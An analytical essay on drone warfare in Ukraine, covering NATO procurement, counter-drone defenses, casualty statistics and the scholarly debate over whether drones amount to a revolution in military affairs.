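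Governments want to buy many drones cheaply and quickly, but Kunertova argues that these aims are hard to achieve together. Drones may be obsolete by the time a contract lasting several years delivers them, but buying in a hurry may mean getting unsafe ones. She recommends flexible contracts and giving commanders some freedom to buy their own drones, much as Ukrainian brigades do. In August 2023, the United States launched Replicator, a program to field thousands of disposable autonomous drones within two years. Britain followed in February 2024 with a plan to spend £4.6 billion on uncrewed systems by 2034.

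Governments are now discussing far larger sums. Pentagon officials have requested almost $75 billion to expand drone capabilities, according to The Spectator Australia. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) says Western governments are racing to buy Ukrainian drones and argues that they should also ask what allowed Ukraine to field new equipment so quickly. Spending more on drones does not show that a ministry can update them before the enemy adapts.

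Officials in Germany and Poland have argued against buying drones long in advance because they go out of date. Waiting makes sense only if industry can expand production very quickly once a war begins, and Matlack and colleagues doubt that German industry can. Kostiuk and colleagues recommend investing in modular production capacity that NATO members can increase when needed. In April 2026, the Jamestown Foundation wrote that Ukraine probably made more drones in a year than all NATO members combined, so the alliance still needed to add a lot of capacity.

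Private companies now provide satellite links, cloud computing and software for drone operations, so Kunertova wants governments to settle in advance who is in command when a company supports an operation, how to protect its staff and where it may sell its products. She also warns that investors can push young companies to skip proper testing.

Western governments already have agencies for working with such companies, but several predate the invasion and are therefore poor evidence of learning from this war. The US Defense Innovation Unit was advising military leaders by 2015, France created its agency in 2018, and NATO members agreed on an accelerator and an investment fund in 2021. As of April 2025, German law prevented its armed forces from buying drones from Donaustahl, a German company whose MAUS drone had proved effective in Ukraine. In February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues found that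 many Western defense institutions were still tied to slow purchasing and rigid requirements. They concluded that NATO's most important shortfall was in learning rather than in any particular weapon.

Operating drones safely means dealing with the exposed signals and bad weather that trouble crews in Ukraine, and preventing the theft of a drone's data. The United States banned purchases of Chinese drones for military use in 2018 and later created Blue UAS, a list of commercial models that have passed security and airworthiness checks. Kunertova notes that companies on the list usually charge more, and that protection against jamming can add thousands of dollars per drone. At those prices, an army cannot afford to lose drones as freely as Ukraine loses $500 FPV drones.

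Crews also need realistic practice. The British Army planned three weeks of training for FPV pilots, but a Ukrainian instructor told Matlack and colleagues that six weeks covered only the basics. Ukrainian soldiers training in Britain complained that civil aviation rules prevented the army from adapting its exercises to drone warfare. In May 2026, the American Irregular Warfare Center was advertising a half-day course on drone warfare, which was only long enough to introduce the subject.

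Kunertova wrote that the technology and tactics for countering drones still needed much improvement. Replicator and the British plan concentrated on attacking with drones, although militias attacked American and coalition bases in Iraq and Syria 150 times between October 2023 and January 2024. Some countries were catching up. Germany and Denmark were buying the Skyranger, a mobile system with a 30 mm cannon and Stinger missiles, and the Dutch army had created platoons to counter drones.

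Russia's adoption of fiber-optic drones has made part of this work less useful. Kunertova describes an American plan to protect overseas bases with an outer ring of electronic warfare, then microwave weapons, then guns or small missiles. The outer ring would not affect fiber-optic drones, so the inner two would have more to stop. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukraine has moved away from jamming toward acoustic and other passive sensors, mobile gun teams and cheap interceptor drones. They report that repeated drone incursions in 2025 forced European governments to reconsider their air defenses, and that cost might still be the main weakness.

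### Whether the lessons transfer

One objection is that Ukraine took up drones partly because it lacked other weapons. A participant in Molloy's first study said that shortages of shells and armored vehicles in 2023 made Ukraine's armed forces rely on drones, robots and electronic warfare. NATO has nuclear weapons and far more air and naval power. With enough shells and control of the air, its forces would need FPV drones less. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* acknowledges that this mainly land-based war may not represent how NATO intends to fight. Phil Ingram, a former colonel in British Army intelligence, told The Spectator Australia that a breakthrough in counter-drone technology could undo an army that relied entirely on drones.

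The value of drones can change even for a force that already knows how to use them. The Taliban flew small drones against the Afghan government, then disbanded their drone unit after taking power in 2021. Kunertova thinks the open terrain and cheaper weapons, such as improvised bombs, probably explain this better than the Taliban's change from insurgents to rulers.

Kostiuk and colleagues grant that NATO differs from Ukraine but argue that it still has to understand how Russia now fights, because Russia would bring the methods it refined in Ukraine to any conflict with the alliance. This holds whether or not NATO's own forces would fight as Ukraine's do. Defense One describes a paper in which Watling concludes that the longer reach of drones and sensors makes NATO's rear areas less safe than its planners assume, and that this favors smaller combat teams and more authority for brigades.

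This reply is strongest on defense, because NATO soldiers could face Russian FPV drones no matter how many shells they had, and would need cover, interceptors and training against them. It helps less in deciding how many attack drones NATO should buy, because that depends on what NATO's artillery and aircraft could do instead. Matlack and colleagues admit that they do not know whether FPV drones will matter as much to NATO forces as they do to Ukraine's.

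Matlack and colleagues also doubt that NATO could copy the system behind those drones in peacetime. Ukrainian volunteers often leave their own labor out of the price, and the war gives them a reason to work quickly. They recommend joint ventures with Ukrainian companies, liaison staff in drone schools and volunteer units, and binding orders that would give manufacturers a predictable income.

But Ukraine's shortages may not be so unusual. Fedirko (2026) argues in *Is Ukraine the future of war?* that both Ukraine and Britain have turned to drones largely because they cannot or will not mobilize the people and industry their ambitions require. Matlack and colleagues observed in early 2025 that few of Europe's leading military powers had wartime levels of ammunition stocks or production. The argument that NATO has enough conventional firepower to do without massed drones may therefore fit the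 United States better than much of Europe.

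## Have drones revolutionized warfare?

How far an army should rebuild itself around drones depends on whether Ukraine is a special case or an early example of how others will have to fight. Much of the argument is about whether drones have revolutionized warfare. Journalists are more willing than experts to say they have, according to a 2025 article by Zakir Rzazade, a doctoral candidate. The Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on expert-media gaps in perceptions of drone warfare* summarizes the finding and adds that the experts disagree among themselves. Some of their disagreement is about the facts of the war, but much of it comes from using different tests for what counts as a revolution.

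### What would count as a revolution

A revolution in military affairs is a change in technology, doctrine and organization that makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. The idea goes back to Soviet theorists of the 1970s and 1980s, who expected networks of sensors and precision weapons to give the first army that mastered them more than a tenfold advantage. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment later put more weight on the operating concepts and organizations needed to exploit such weapons, and the 1991 Gulf War became the standard example. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defense minister, recounts this history in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* and thinks the war in Ukraine meets the definition.

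For Zagorodnyuk, a technology revolutionizes warfare only if it makes armies that stick to established doctrine "decisively noncompetitive", not just less efficient. Railways and the telegraph fail this test, in his view, because they transformed supply and command in the nineteenth century but left battlefield doctrine largely intact.

Historians also speak of an even larger change, a "military revolution". The spread of firearms in early modern Europe, for example, changed states as well as armies. Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth ask whether drone warfare belongs in this category, and Touret (2025), in *Design, Destroy, Dominate*, thinks the mass use of drones in Ukraine appears to meet the conditions. One possible sign is that civilians have started making weapons, which normally only states and their contractors make. Zarembo and Csernatoni (2024), in *Civil Society as Arms Producer*, found that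 seven of 38 Ukrainian drone producers were clearly nonprofit. However, their study covers 2022 and 2023, and volunteering in an emergency may not outlast it.

The answer also depends on whether one looks at tactical, operational or strategic effects. Tactical effects concern a fight between units, for instance whether a tank survives crossing a field. Operational effects concern a whole campaign, including whether an army can gather, supply and move its forces. Strategic effects concern the outcome of the war. An analyst who counts wrecked vehicles and another who tracks the front line can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether drones have revolutionized warfare.

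### The case for evolution

The best-known skeptical argument predates most of the evidence from Ukraine. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, by Antonio Calcara and four co-authors (International Security, 2022), disputes the claims that drones favor the attacker, narrow the gap between weak and strong, and remove close combat from the battlefield. It describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which aircraft try to reach their targets without being detected and air defenses try to detect them without being hit. Drones face the same contest and need support from other forces to do well in it. The paper's evidence comes from Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh.

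The theory fits the Bayraktar TB2's decline over Ukraine very well. It fits FPV drones less well, because avoiding detection matters little when the crew can replace a lost $500 drone with another. In *Evolution Not Revolution*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Pettyjohn (2024) observed that both armies replaced their losses with more cheap drones instead of paying to protect them against jamming.

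People on the ground still have to hide, however, and sometimes they succeed. On November 13, 2026, Russian troops attacked toward Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in fog. Even though they were attacking, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces counted 437 Russian soldiers hit that day, 36 percent fewer than the 688 counted the day before, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. Fog also makes hits harder to film, so part of the drop may be hits that weren't counted.

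Of the three claims that Calcara and co-authors rejected, the claim that drones help weaker sides against stronger ones now looks the most defensible. Even Olchowski, in his skeptical March 2026 commentary *Drones do not win wars*, accepts that drones helped Ukraine limit a stronger opponent's advantage.

Pettyjohn wrote with two years of the war to draw on. She concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield, but in an evolutionary way. Her premises have held up unevenly:

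| Premise in February 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| People pilot most drones | Still largely true |
| Drones are not broadly networked | Much weaker, at least for Ukraine |
| Small drones have local effects | True of FPV drones, but larger one-way drones now reach well behind the front |
| The enemy quickly copies innovations | True of many designs, less so of crews and satellite links |
| Massed artillery dominates outcomes | Doubtful, since drones now appear to cause most casualties |

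Zagorodnyuk concedes the point about pilots and calls fully autonomous weapons immature. Networks have improved more, and he writes that Ukraine's Delta system can cut the time between finding and striking a target to minutes or even seconds. Coordination with other forces is still a problem. In RUSI's *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts* (November 2026), Watling writes that larger Ukrainian gains will depend on closing the gap between ground and drone forces.

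Ukraine's "middle strike" campaign against targets roughly 20 to 200 km behind the front shows the change in reach most clearly. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*, from May 2026, describes drones with 107 kg warheads destroying air defenses. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the newspaper that Russian depots and command posts once stood 60 to 80 km back and had moved to 100 or 120 km. He also claimed that some Russian units had cut diesel use by up to 20 percent. These are one Ukrainian soldier's estimates, but they describe an operational effect, and Pettyjohn had found no such effect from small drones.

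Copying has proved harder than it looked in 2024. Rob Lee, an American specialist on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had closed the gap for a while in 2025. It then lost access to Starlink, for which it has no equivalent. It also struggled to find pilots, and according to Putiata, a drive to recruit students met only 16 percent of its target over four months. Russia is still catching up, though. Watling reports that its experiments with mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's signals, are beginning to let it hit vehicles well behind Ukrainian lines. He adds that American interference with the satellite terminals Ukraine uses will make Ukraine's middle strikes less efficient.

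Copying is weak evidence against a revolution, because two armies that adopt the same weapon may both have to fight differently even if neither gains an edge. Copying matters a great deal if a revolution means a huge advantage for whoever gets there first, as the Soviet theorists thought, but it matters little if the test is whether the old methods still work, as Zagorodnyuk proposes. Pettyjohn allowed that drones might revolutionize warfare once they became more autonomous and better connected, so someone could accept her verdict for 2024 and reach a different one today.

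### The case for a revolution

In 2023 the journal Defense and Security Analysis ran a debate on whether drones have revolutionized warfare. Its introduction, *Military technology and revolutions in warfare* (2023), places the question within an older debate about how far technology alone can change how wars go. DeVore, quoted by Zarembo and Csernatoni, argued there that the war in Ukraine "can rightfully lay claim to being the world's first 'drone war'", comparing it to World War I as the first air war. The comparison works well for scale, but it is less clearly an argument for a revolution, since aircraft did not decide World War I and armies took decades to work out what aircraft could do.

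Kreps and Lushenko, whose title includes the question of whether drones are evolutionary, revolutionary or both, took a middle position in the same debate. Drones can be both if they have changed how units fight without changing how wars end.

Zagorodnyuk's case is more complete because it concerns doctrine. Since the 1990s, Western armies have relied on small numbers of expensive, accurate weapons. With cheap drones, an army no longer has to choose between accuracy and numbers. He also argues, as Kunertova does in her discussion of the "air littoral", that control of the upper sky no longer protects the troops below. Constant surveillance exposes large formations to attack before they can assemble, so Russia now attacks in groups of a few soldiers. Zagorodnyuk thinks the change favors defenders for now, whereas earlier revolutions generally favored attackers.

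Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) reports that skeptics see drone dominance in Ukraine as a patchwork of improvisations that hides the weaknesses of both sides. Zagorodnyuk replies that the methods Ukraine developed are useful to others too. His best example is Iran, whose Shahed drones hit bases and infrastructure in the Gulf in 2026 despite American air power. According to the Kyiv Independent, they did more than $1 billion in damage to US facilities. This is good evidence that cheap long-range drones can strain a rich country's air defenses, but it does not show whether FPV drones could stop a ground attack by an army that controls the air, which is the case NATO doctrine assumes.

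Hedgehog, a 2025 exercise in Estonia, came closer to that case. A small team of Ukrainian drone operators and Estonian territorial troops "eliminated" a NATO mechanized formation. Olchowski warns against reading much into a single tactical episode and recalls Polish exercises of the 1930s that led to the conclusion that a dug-in infantry regiment would crush attacking tanks. In September 1939, the infantry had no time to dig in and did not know where the tanks would come from.

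### How many losses drones cause

The most common statistic in this debate is the share of casualties caused by drones. Meduza cites Ukrainian estimates of more than 70 percent for both armies in 2025. The Kyiv Independent puts it at around 80 percent in 2026. Zagorodnyuk writes that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's force and inflict over 80 percent of Russian casualties. The American Irregular Warfare Center reported 96 percent in May 2026.

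Ukraine's defense ministry has published the most detailed count, which attributes 302,000 Russian casualties to drones between January 1 and October 25, 2026, with monthly totals between about 26,000 and 34,000. According to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), each strike has a video in Delta, and Brave1, the government's defense innovation cluster, has checked it. This makes the count far better evidence than a commander's impression. In *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*, Mukhina (2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, says the real toll is higher because pilots count only verified losses.

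To turn this count into a share, one also needs the total from all causes. Ukraine's defense minister said that 35,203 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in April, and the ministry's drone count for that month is 33,961:

drone share = 33,961 ÷ 35,203 ≈ 96 percent

The result matches the Irregular Warfare Center's figure, but it is probably too high. Attack drones film their targets, while mines and rifles do not, so if the minister's total also relies heavily on video, it will leave out many of the soldiers that other weapons killed. That total also excludes light wounds, which the drone count may include.

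Drone crews also have a reason to record everything. Olchowski describes a Ukrainian program that awards units points for verified hits and lets them exchange the points for equipment. Checking the videos should catch invented hits, though it may be harder to spot two crews claiming the same wounded soldier.

Independent evidence suggests that drones waste fewer shots than artillery. The Irregular Warfare Center compares units in one sector in February 2026, using data that a Ukrainian drone operator posted online. Artillery had an efficiency of 0.5 to 1.5 percent, and FPV drones 50 to 60 percent. If efficiency means hits per shot, artillery needed between 67 and 200 shells for each hit, and drone crews needed about two drones. The FPV figure is somewhat higher than the 43 percent Jajcay's team achieved. But gunners often fire to keep soldiers in their trenches or to wreck a position, and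 a hit rate doesn't measure how well they do this.

Nearly all these numbers come from Ukraine, which has an interest in them, and none is likely to be accurate to the nearest ten percent. Still, they make it likely that drones cause most casualties at the front. It is harder to say how much of this is due to the drones themselves. Meduza suggested in 2025 that both armies were using less artillery partly to save scarce shells. Russian methods also matter. Rushton (2026) reports in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* that October 2026 was Russia's worst month of the war for losses, and that Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps blamed this partly on rigid orders. A junior commander with a deadline cannot call off a failing attack, so the same drones can hit more soldiers.

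### Movement without a decision

The difficulty of moving near the front is better evidence of a revolution than the casualty figures, because both armies have changed how they attack. In 2022 Ukrainian antitank crews regularly fired at Russian vehicles from a couple of kilometers or less. By mid-2025, according to Meduza, a gray zone of 5 km or more separated the two sides, and soldiers often had to walk the last few miles to their positions. The think tank CEPA describes "kill zones" 10 to 20 km deep in which drones regularly destroy people and equipment. In early 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, began sending very small assault teams forward at dawn, at dusk or in bad weather, and both armies later adopted the method.

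Drones have made the stalemate much harder to break, though they did not create it on their own. Meduza notes that rapid advances were already impossible before drones came to dominate. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) examines Operation Vivaldi, a successful Ukrainian offensive north of Sloviansk. Preparations began in May, and over the summer Ukrainian forces choked off supplies to the drone operators and electronic warfare crews behind the Russian line. In the fall, small assault groups took the ground. After months of work, Ukrainian forces had advanced 10 to 15 km, which Meduza considers typical for this stage of the war. Watling is a little more hopeful and sees a growing capacity for combined arms maneuver in some Ukrainian formations.

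Skeptics mainly argue that drones have not produced a decisive result. Small Wars Journal's *Drones Are Game-Changing, But They Are Not the Answer* (2025) lists what land forces must do to win: take ground, retake it, clear it, hold it, seal borders and protect civilians. It argues that drones are tactically effective but strategically indecisive because they cannot control territory, which all of these tasks require. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Fried (2025) also describes a tactical revolution but doubts the strategic impact, partly because counter-drone measures are developing quickly.

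Eric Wesley, a retired American general who advises a counterdrone company, makes a similar argument, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute. He compares the drone to the machine gun of World War I, which made movement deadly until the tank partly restored it. The analogy supports the opposing view more than he acknowledges. Armies took four years to find an answer to the machine gun, and those that meanwhile attacked in the old way lost enormous numbers of men. That comes close to Zagorodnyuk's definition of a revolution.

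The skeptics' test is also very demanding, because hardly any weapon takes and holds ground without infantry. A fairer strategic question is whether drones have changed what each side can hope to achieve. The Small Wars Journal article claimed in August 2025 that Ukraine's drones had done next to nothing to shift the balance, which is harder to defend now. In April 2026 Russia took 141 square kilometers and lost about 250 soldiers killed or seriously wounded for each one, if the Ukrainian figures are right. By November, Watling reported, Russia was losing more soldiers than it recruited, and its forces were on track to shrink for the first time since 2022. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judged it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run its course, although Ukraine gained no ground in the last week of November.

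Drones have probably helped deny Russia a victory, which is a strategic effect, but they have not brought Ukraine victory. Watling expects the war to continue into its sixth year. The evidence for a revolution is still weak at the strategic level, but it is strong at the tactical level and fairly strong at the operational level, at least for two armies that cannot control the air.

### Kunertova's place in the debate

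In her Bulletin article of February 2023, Kunertova called the changes evolutionary. In her 2025 papers, she wrote that small drones have transformed the battlefield. She has not necessarily changed her view, since Pettyjohn also wrote that drones had transformed the battlefield and still called the process evolution.

Kunertova's estimate of cheap drones has clearly risen. In early 2023 she expected cheap one-way drones such as the Shahed to have no major military impact. *Learning the Right Lessons* says that converted hobby drones have proved their tactical value in high-intensity war, both as cameras and as ammunition. It adds that drones now achieve more for their cost and that the airspace above the troops matters more in land operations. Much of this shift reflects changes in the war, since massed FPV attacks began only after the Bulletin article appeared. Her view of drones' strategic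 value has barely changed. Her 2025 view that they are no "silver-bullet" for victory is close to her 2023 verdict.

Scholars have tended to cite "Drones have boots" as support. Zarembo and Csernatoni cite what appears to be its opening page for the claim that security scholars undervalued what drones could do for an individual soldier and did not expect them to be used on a large scale. Molloy also draws on the paper, and none of the three disputes the idea in its title. However, Zarembo and Csernatoni cite another of Kunertova's 2023 publications in a sentence saying that small drones need little training and no supporting infrastructure. Taken literally, that would contradict the idea that drones have boots, and Jajcay's account of months spent learning to fly FPV drones suggests the claim about training is wrong.

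Drones can revolutionize warfare and still depend on people, because the definition of a revolution includes changes in doctrine and organization, which are changes in what people do. Zagorodnyuk cites Andrew Marshall and Andrew Krepinevich, who helped develop the American concept of such a revolution, as holding that these changes often matter more than the technology. He also writes that much of the "intelligence" in drone warfare still belongs to operators and their teams. He and Kunertova largely agree about how drones work, even if they would describe the result differently.

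Kunertova's argument conflicts with the idea that an army can revolutionize how it fights just by acquiring drones. Russia had the factories and designs to make drones in huge numbers. But when it moved its drone units into a central force, many of the brigades responsible for attacking and defending lost their own drone crews and became less able to do either, according to Putiata.
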